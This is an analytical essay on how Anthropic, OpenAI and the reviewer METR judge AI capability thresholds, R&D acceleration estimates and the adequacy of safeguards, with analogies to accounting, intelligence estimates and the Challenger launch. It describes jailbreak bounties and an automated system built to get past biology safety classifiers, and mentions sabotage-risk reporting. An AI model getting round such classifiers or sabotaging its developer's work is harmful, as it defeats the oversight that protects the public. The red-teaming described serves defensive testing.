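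The survey's title and opening line told staff that their answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out. The table with the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR did not object to mentioning the purpose but recommended more neutral wording.

### A correct verdict from an imprecise review

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, though it found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only that evidence. It relied instead on its own evaluations and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research.

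The people who signed the report in February could not have known what months of public use would show. As far as anyone can tell, they reached the right answer, but their review might have given the same answer for a considerably more capable model. An accurate verdict on Opus 4.6 is therefore little evidence that the next review would catch a more dangerous model, just as accurate accounts don't prove that a management review works.

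A weakness of METR's review was that the pilot arrangement between the two organisations let Anthropic veto publication of the whole review. METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing, and hopes to limit this power to redacting sensitive details in future.

Anthropic published no rule for which survey results would have changed the verdict. Five people dissented in the first round. That would have changed the verdict if one dissent was enough, but not if it took a majority, which was nine people. The choice between these rules matters more than most of the problems METR found, and Anthropic could have made it before sending out the survey.

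Perhaps no survey result, even 16 "yes" answers, would have changed Anthropic's verdict. Staff answered a question about replacing an entry-level researcher, while the threshold in the risk report concerns the work of large, top-tier teams. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 might be approaching the level of entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks, but still considered the model far from being able to automate all of the company's AI research. The question better fits an older threshold for fully automating entry-level research work. Anthropic had applied that threshold earlier the same month and determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it.

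A "no" at entry level is still good evidence against full automation, because replacing a top-tier team is harder. It is weaker evidence about the other half of the threshold, which covers models that "dramatically accelerate" research. METR describes a case in which AI systems write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people choose the direction of the research. Progress could then be far faster even though no team had been fully automated. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but it found no argument for this in the report and wanted an explicit one.

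### The August report and its test scores

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. Its clearest evaluations had saturated by then, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Models still scored below the maximum on one internal test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the scores as 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2.

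A developer could state what score on such a test it would treat as full automation, so that readers could see how far the best model falls short. This would improve on a survey with no decision rule. But the 0.6 cutoff in February had little force because Anthropic had not said what would follow from crossing it. A cutoff also needs to allow for noise. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below Mythos Preview, although Anthropic describes a third model as broadly similar to both, so a gap of a few points may not reflect a difference in ability.

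Someone also has to show that the test measures the ability to do the job. The staff surveyed in February thought that Opus 4.6 fell short mainly on long, ambiguous work and setting priorities. If a test consists of short tasks with clear goals, a model could pass the line and still be unable to replace a researcher. The developer would then have a good reason to disregard the line, but outsiders would struggle to tell that reason from an excuse. For its verdict on AI research, Anthropic also relies on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, a numerical threshold that has its own problems.

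### Clarified or moved?

The August report also applied new wording to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had changed it on 26 May 2026, and the differences from the February version go beyond the verb:

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Whom it helps | Moderately resourced teams, including ones backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
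| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The Next Web reports that Anthropic now believes its models may give significant uplift, or help, to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. In February, Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors. Over those six months, Anthropic came closer to judging that its models met the old threshold, while the threshold's wording changed.

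Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of policy versions that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". There is good reason to believe this, because the company had called this threat model "inherently uncertain" in February, and the new version describes a situation that reviewers can examine. The team must be able to design, test, produce and spread the weapon using the model, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Reviewers are more likely to agree about whether a team still needs such a specialist than about whether it received significant help. The lower bar for harm also makes the threshold stricter in one respect.

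One argument that the developer moved the threshold is that it concluded its models might provide significant help when the threshold no longer included the words "significantly help". Zvi thinks the new wording is reasonable as a main scenario, but he worries that looking only at models that replace scarce experts could miss other routes to a weapon. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically falls short of a threshold. He thinks developers should be able to relax their rules, because otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but that the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

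One way to settle the argument is to apply both wordings to the same cases. A clarification should resolve cases that readers disputed without changing the result in cases where they agreed. Suppose a model saves a skilled team a year of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist for the final steps. Most readers would call that significant help, so the model meets the old threshold but not the new one. Now suppose a model replaces the specialist entirely, but the weapon would be about as deadly as COVID-19. That model meets only the new threshold.

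By this standard, Anthropic changed the threshold so that a model must do more to reach it, but the resulting harm need not be as great. Whether the August verdict would have been different under the old wording depends on the harm requirement. If the weapons in question could not have caused harm "far beyond" COVID-19, the models would have passed under either version.

When a company changes an accounting policy, it generally has to restate earlier figures so that readers can compare the years. Similarly, the first time an AI developer applies a rewritten threshold, it could give its verdict under both the old and the new wording, so that readers could see whether the rewrite changed the verdict.

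### The "cannot rule out" default

Much of the argument over the February survey is about what a developer should do when the evidence does not settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The developer can decide such cases with a default rule, treating the model either as below the threshold until someone shows otherwise or as having reached it until someone rules that out.

Anthropic used the more cautious rule for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with the stronger protections required for models that reach the threshold. OpenAI reasoned the same way about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached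 the "critical" level and had paused internal work on it that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI determined that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity.

A reviewer can make two kinds of error: missing a model that has reached the threshold, or raising a false alarm about one that has not. The default rule decides which of these errors unclear evidence will produce. Take 100 models with these invented results, and assume that clear evidence is always right:

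| | Evidence clear | Evidence unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has reached the threshold | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Has not reached it | 50 | 30 | 80 |

If unclear evidence means "not reached", the developer misses 12 dangerous models and raises no false alarms. If unclear evidence means "reached", it misses none but places unnecessary restrictions on 30 models. The cautious rule is better whenever

12 × (cost of a miss) > 30 × (cost of a false alarm)

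or in other words when a miss costs more than 2.5 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss could mean an epidemic and a false alarm means that some biologists have their questions blocked, this condition is easy to meet. It is harder to meet if the false alarm would delay a whole line of research or require security that the company has not yet built.

The rule makes the review stricter but no better at distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones, because the 42 unclear cases remain unclear whichever verdict they get. As tests saturate, more cases become unclear and the default determines more of the verdicts. If all 100 were unclear, the developer would give every model the same verdict and either miss the 20 dangerous ones or restrict the 80 harmless ones.

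The default verdict when evidence is unclear changes what a developer gains from testing. If unclear evidence counts as "not reached", a weak test does the developer no harm and may even help it. The news site gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement skew verdicts on biological risk towards "not crossed", and it proposes intermediate warning levels to push doubtful cases towards caution. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer that wants to avoid restrictions has to produce evidence good enough to justify avoiding them.

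Developers don't apply the rule everywhere. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out its older threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. According to gentic.news, Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold but introduced protective measures for that threshold anyway.

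"Rule out" also needs a definition, and it is no more precise than "remote" in the accounting rules. A developer might mean that the chance is below 50%, below 5% or below 0.1%. The answers Anthropic received from 16 of its staff could support only the first. A promise to act whenever the developer cannot rule out a danger is demanding if the threshold is 0.1% but very weak if it is 50%.

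## Does putting a number in the threshold make the judgment precise?

The phrase "significantly help" gives a reviewer no figure to check against. Anthropic's threshold for AI research does include one. A company reaches the threshold by making two years' worth of progress in one year, if AI is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and METR both applied that threshold, using much of the same data, and still found it hard to say whether Anthropic had reached it.

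### What has to double

A developer can meet the threshold in two ways, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains. One is to have a model that could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is acceleration, for which Anthropic's policy sets these conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at baseline.
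- It compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The factor of 2 is exact, but people have to judge what the baseline is, how to measure progress, how much of the change is due to AI, and whether to count progress that has not happened yet.

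Anthropic also notes that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. A team that writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

In its public risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

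METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. According to Zinner, however, METR noted that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

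"Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.1. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The February staff survey had a similar fault, because its lowest answer covered every probability below 50%.

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on about 15 interviews and an analysis of Anthropic's internal data. METR's staff estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking all the evidence together, they judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In a comment quoted by Zvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report as showing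 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned the other way, because they were judging the situation in July.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its position to investors. On 26 October, it warned in its prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

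The two statements are compatible because one is about a single released model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have reached the opposite conclusion.

### Twice as fast as what?

An acceleration is the ratio of the current pace to a baseline pace, so its size depends as much on the baseline as on the current pace. Suppose a company's score on some index of ability now rises by 18 points a year. The acceleration is 2x if the baseline is 9 points a year, and 1.5x if it is 12.

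METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. It cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, part of the measured acceleration is a return to a normal pace.

Anthropic's policy offers some protection against a flattering choice of baseline, because it also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress achieved without AI. But the verdict could depend on how many months count as "extended". In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, although it believed that AI had since helped sustain the faster trend. If that period of faster progress counts as "extended" progress made without AI, it becomes the new baseline, and the acceleration since then is much smaller than 1.9. If it was too short to count, the older, slower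 baseline stands.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this figure was subjective and very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

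That share affects more than the condition about AI's part in the doubling. It also determines the pace Anthropic would expect without AI, which is one of the two baselines. Suppose that progress is exactly twice as fast as it used to be and that 80% of the increase comes from AI. Setting the old pace at 1, AI has added 0.8 and everything else has added 0.2. Without AI, the pace would now be 1.2, so AI makes progress

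2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67

times as fast as it would otherwise be. The company has doubled its pace compared with its own past but not compared with a present without AI. With the AI share still at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.67 times the old one before AI could be said to have doubled it.

This sum assumes that the contributions are independent, but new staff may achieve more because they have AI to help them. Still, it shows how two reviewers could accept every figure METR published and disagree about the verdict because they compared the pace with different baselines.

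### Which measure of progress?

METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Other measures of the same company's acceleration produce very different figures:

| Measure | Increase | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9× | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| AECI, in the system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones |
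| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4× | The wider trend |
| Lines of code per engineer per day | 8× | Quantity of code, not quality |
| Staff polls on Slack | About 12× | Employees' impressions of their own productivity |

The figure for all developers comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

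The two largest figures are the easiest to dismiss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged that the company's eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because staff answered by clicking an emoji. Claims about productivity are also ambiguous. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested one way to make that claim definite. It could mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes. Redwood Research thought the claim was very unlikely to be true in that sense.

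The benchmark index is better, but it mostly covers tasks that testers can specify clearly and grade automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selection makes AI look more capable at real research than it is. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI could complete reliably grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations had implied. He used little data from Anthropic, so his argument gives a reason to doubt the index but not a competing estimate for that company. METR also acknowledged that the index might exaggerate the improvement, but added that progress could speed up further as AI automates more research tasks.

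Even with the index settled, the estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data could not show which was right.

### An interval that contains 2

METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 has the threshold inside it. A reviewer could turn that result into a verdict in at least three ways:

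| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Reached" only if the evidence shows it | Is the bottom of the interval above 2? No, it is 1.5 | Not reached |
| Go by the best estimate | Is the estimate at least 2? No, it is 1.9 | Not reached |
| "Reached" unless the evidence rules it out | Is the top of the interval below 2? No, it is 2.8 | Reached |

The number in the threshold doesn't help anyone choose between these rules. Developers face the same choice of default rule with thresholds in words.

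The result is far from settling whether the threshold has been crossed. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred at 1.9 with an upper confidence limit of 2.8, the probability that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 40%. This is an approximation, because a confidence interval doesn't strictly give such a probability. A developer that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would do nothing, while one that acts when the chance is above 5% would have acted long before.

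Better measurement would not help much. To rule out a doubling with an estimate of 1.9, METR would have to bring the top of the interval down from 2.8 to below 2. On the same logarithmic scale, that means shrinking the upper margin of error to less than a seventh of its size. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so METR would need more than 50 times as much data. It would still have to choose between the assumptions that produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, because its interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

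So the review could distinguish an acceleration of 1.2 from one of 4, but not 1.9 from 2.1. An auditor would call the review too imprecise for a threshold at exactly 2, just as a controller whose forecasts may be off by $3 million cannot enforce a $0.4 million trigger.

The number still made the disagreement more useful. METR could compare 1.97 with "less than a factor of 2", explain what was wrong with the description, and show which assumptions changed the estimate and by how much. If Anthropic had written only that AI had not yet "dramatically accelerated" its research, an outsider would have struggled to find the point of disagreement.

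### When expected progress counts

Anthropic resolved the uncertainty in November by relying on the word "expect". It is reasonable to let a developer do this because benchmark scores reflect research that has already been finished. By the time the scores show a doubling, the developer may have been working at the faster pace for months. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

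But an expectation needs a time limit. Suppose a company's acceleration is 1.3 and it expects that figure to grow by 20% a year. It will pass 2 in about two years and four months, so the company has met the threshold if it looks three years ahead but not if it looks only one year ahead. With no limit, any company that expects to keep accelerating could say it has already met the threshold. In its filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

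The evidence for an expectation is also harder for outsiders to examine. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material the redactions prevented it from sharing. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He may be right, but one of the main advantages of a number is that a second person can recompute it, and the public cannot recompute this one. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

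The effect of the determination is also unclear. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is sharply critical of the company, points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. At least part of the delay therefore came before the determination. Critics note that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one.

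### Thresholds stated as probabilities

Anthropic's number measures the speed of research, which is only a warning sign of danger. Developers could instead limit the danger itself. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use limits of this kind.

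A numerical risk limit is attractive because it states directly what society is willing to tolerate. A capability threshold leaves that implicit, so nobody can tell whether "significantly help" corresponds to one extra death a year or a million. A numerical limit would also let people compare one danger with another, which is impossible when each threshold uses different qualitative terms.

But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If the estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly in those decisions.

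Researchers have since tried to produce the estimates. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts used benchmark scores to estimate these quantities, and a computer simulation combined the estimates.

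The weakness of this method is that uncertain factors multiply. Suppose criminals make 200 attacks a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is

200 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year.

If each of the three factors could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the true figure could be from about $0.7 million to $540 million. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the plausible range would still run from about $3 million to $130 million. A limit of $50 million would fall well inside that range, so the verdict would again depend on the default rule.

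Even so, the model is useful to a reviewer. Someone who thinks the 5% success rate is too low can change it to 10%, see the damage double, and ask for evidence about that one factor. In a written argument that attacks are "unlikely to cause severe harm", the same disagreement could go unnoticed.

### Putting numbers beside the words

A less ambitious approach keeps verdicts in words but defines the words in numbers. Intelligence agencies have more experience of this than AI developers do. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how his staff had reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia in 1951. A State Department official asked him what that meant. Kent had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an invasion, which surprised the official, who had assumed they were much lower.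 Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed a scale that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015) sets an official scale for US intelligence agencies, in which "unlikely" means 20% to 45% and "likely" means 55% to 80%.

A scale does little good if readers have to look it up. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of presenting the directive's definitions on 924 people. Participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets right after the phrase, compared with 32% when they saw no definitions. Giving the definitions in a link or a pop-up made little difference. A developer that defined "rule out" as "below 5%" in an appendix could therefore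 expect many readers to keep using their own definition.

Evidence also suggests that exact numbers carry information that phrases lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events. They found that rounding the forecasts to the coarser categories of verbal scales, which removes distinctions such as that between 60% and 75%, consistently made them less accurate.

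This result is encouraging for anyone who wants experts to give figures, but it may not transfer to AI catastrophes. The forecasters answered questions that were soon settled, so researchers could check whether events they gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time. Nobody can run that check on estimates of whether a model will help cause an epidemic. Experts could still practise on related questions with known answers, such as whether a group of volunteers will complete a laboratory task, but doing well on those would not guarantee good estimates of catastrophic risk.

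A scale removes the kind of disagreement Kent discovered, where people agree about the facts but read the word differently. Someone still has to make the estimate, as with the accountants' "probable".

### When nobody has the number

Demanding figures can also do harm, because people with a serious concern but no figure may lose the argument. A well-known example is the debate on the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, which the Rogers Commission later investigated.

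Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast was far below that. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, was pressed to quantify his concern. He later told the commission that he had no data to quantify it, but knew that a colder launch was "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The next day an O-ring seal failed and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

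Asking for evidence was reasonable in itself, and the engineers had better evidence than they realised. They had looked mainly at flights on which O-rings had been damaged. These included one at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature made little difference. The commission added the flights without damage:

| Temperature of the O-rings | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
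| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, later used the flight data to estimate at least a 13% probability of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F.

NASA's managers had a figure that looked far more precise than anything the engineers could offer. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The flight record could not support the managers' figure, because 24 flights without a loss were still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 12%.

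The burden of proof mattered as much as the statistics. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, told the commission that contractors normally had to prove they were ready to launch, but this time they had felt they had to prove that launching was unsafe. Under the usual rule, an engineer's inability to quantify the danger would have been a reason to wait.

The engineers' recommendation did contain a number, a limit of 53°F, which was the lowest temperature anyone had tried. Checking it took only a thermometer, with no need to estimate the probability of disaster. The limit was crude, since a shuttle might well have flown safely at 50°F, but NASA and Thiokol could not have disagreed about whether the launch temperature was below it. Anthropic's factor of 2 is closer to what people worry about, but no instrument can measure it.

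## What does it take to call safeguards adequate?

Anyone could check the Challenger launch against the engineers' limit of 53°F, because it was clear what to measure. It is much less clear what to measure when an AI developer concludes that its safeguards are adequate. A lock that is adequate against a passing thief for one night may be useless against a locksmith who has a month.

A claim that safeguards are adequate is incomplete unless the developer specifies whom they must stop, which harm they must prevent, how long they must hold, and how much risk may remain. For example, a developer might claim that, for the next six months, nobody with only an undergraduate science degree will be able to use the model to make a known biological weapon, with a remaining risk below 1 in 10,000.

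In industries such as aviation, engineers support claims like this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The context can cover the first three parts of the claim, but "acceptably" does not specify the fourth. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable.

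### Whom, what, how long and how much

Anthropic's stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include defences against theft of a model's weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), these defences cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown methods of attack. Anthropic says no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop those insiders or states.

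The list of attackers that safeguards must stop can also change. Until May 2025, the only insiders whom Anthropic explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. That month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and it also released its first model with ASL-3 protections. By narrowing the list, a company can change its judgment from "inadequate" to "adequate" without improving its security. Anthropic did publish the change, so readers could take it into account.

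The right list also depends on the model. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that safeguards on its 2025 models mostly aimed to keep novices from recreating known weapons, because those models were too weak to help a sophisticated user much. Anthropic can no longer say this of its current models, so it now restricts a wide range of biological questions. Sophisticated users are harder to stop without also blocking scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* notes that these users disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and that ordinary research can look dangerous too. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

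Safeguards that are adequate for one harm may be inadequate for another. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, outside their assigned work. Zvi agreed with Anthropic that the contractors were unlikely to have used it for biological weapons. He worried much more about distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack quite precisely, as one in which the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that produce a real improvement on tests of coding, cyberattacks or biology. It says its defences against deliberate attempts are "not yet highly robust".

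The time limit matters because attackers learn. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Adequate safeguards can therefore become inadequate even if nobody changes them. They can also become inadequate if the company uses them to protect a more capable model.

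Anthropic describes the remaining risk with terms such as "very low" and "low". Zvi objects that these have no strict definition, which makes the conclusion partly a matter of impression. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic did publish some estimates, which Zvi reports:

| Step | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A given group tries to develop the weapon | 1% to 10% |
| It succeeds, if it tries | 1% to 10% |
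| Someone releases the weapon within a decade, if it exists | 5% to 20% |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the overall figures in Zvi's account. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom. Without a limit to compare it with, a reader can't tell how much of that range counts as "low".

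### Process criteria

The easiest criteria to check are those about what a developer has done. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse, with four layers:

- limits on who can use the model with fewer restrictions
- classifiers that check requests and answers as they happen
- slower, more detailed monitoring afterwards
- a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that it should refuse

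The security plan was longer, and included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the model's weights and planting fake copies of the weights as bait for intruders. Two reviewers would probably agree about whether Anthropic had taken these steps, so process criteria do well on reproducibility.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, also relies heavily on process. AiNews describes how a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders. This process determines who reads the evidence and in what order. They must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard no more precise than "adequate".

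In August 2026, the concern about Astra's cyber abilities also led OpenAI to extend the tighter security it required for that model to all its other cyber-related work. The company introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before wider internal use. A reviewer can easily check that the evaluation took place, but deciding whether the result was good enough takes judgment.

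A developer can follow every step and still have weak safeguards. Anthropic learned from an outside tip about the contractors' access to its models and cut it off within 90 minutes. That would satisfy a rule requiring containment within two hours of discovery, even though the contractors had already had access for several weeks.

Counting completed steps can also mislead. One of Anthropic's security goals for July 2027 is to finish "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, but the company introduces the goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link. Anthropic could meet this goal and still leave a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

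### Comparative criteria

A comparative criterion requires safeguards or tests to be at least as good as some reference. Anthropic's roadmap, for example, requires protections "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". A reviewer can check this by running the same attacks against both systems, without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But matching the original system is not enough if that system would be inadequate for today's models and attackers.

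A more ambitious example is Anthropic's February 2026 goal of building an internal method for getting past its own classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The method was meant to match or exceed "the current collective abilities" of all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic would judge this in a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

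Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) marks the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered 8 questions and 3 generations of classifiers, or 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

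Luck is a poor explanation for this result. The 24 pairs are not independent, because an attack on one generation of classifiers may well work on the next. But even counting only the 8 questions, the system came out ahead on all of them, and the chance of that would be

(1/2)^8 = 1/256

if it and the best human were evenly matched. The speed is useful too, since Anthropic can fix a weakness sooner if it finds it sooner.

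However, the comparison doesn't quite match Anthropic's goal, which was to equal the participants' collective abilities. Anthropic reported results against the best single submission in each pair. Suppose the system finds one excellent attack on a question, while participants find 30 weaker attacks of different kinds. The system wins the comparison, but if engineers fix only the weakness it found, the other 30 attacks may still work. In its summary, Anthropic doesn't explain how it scored the submissions or combined the findings, but it plans to publish a fuller account. Anthropic also set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

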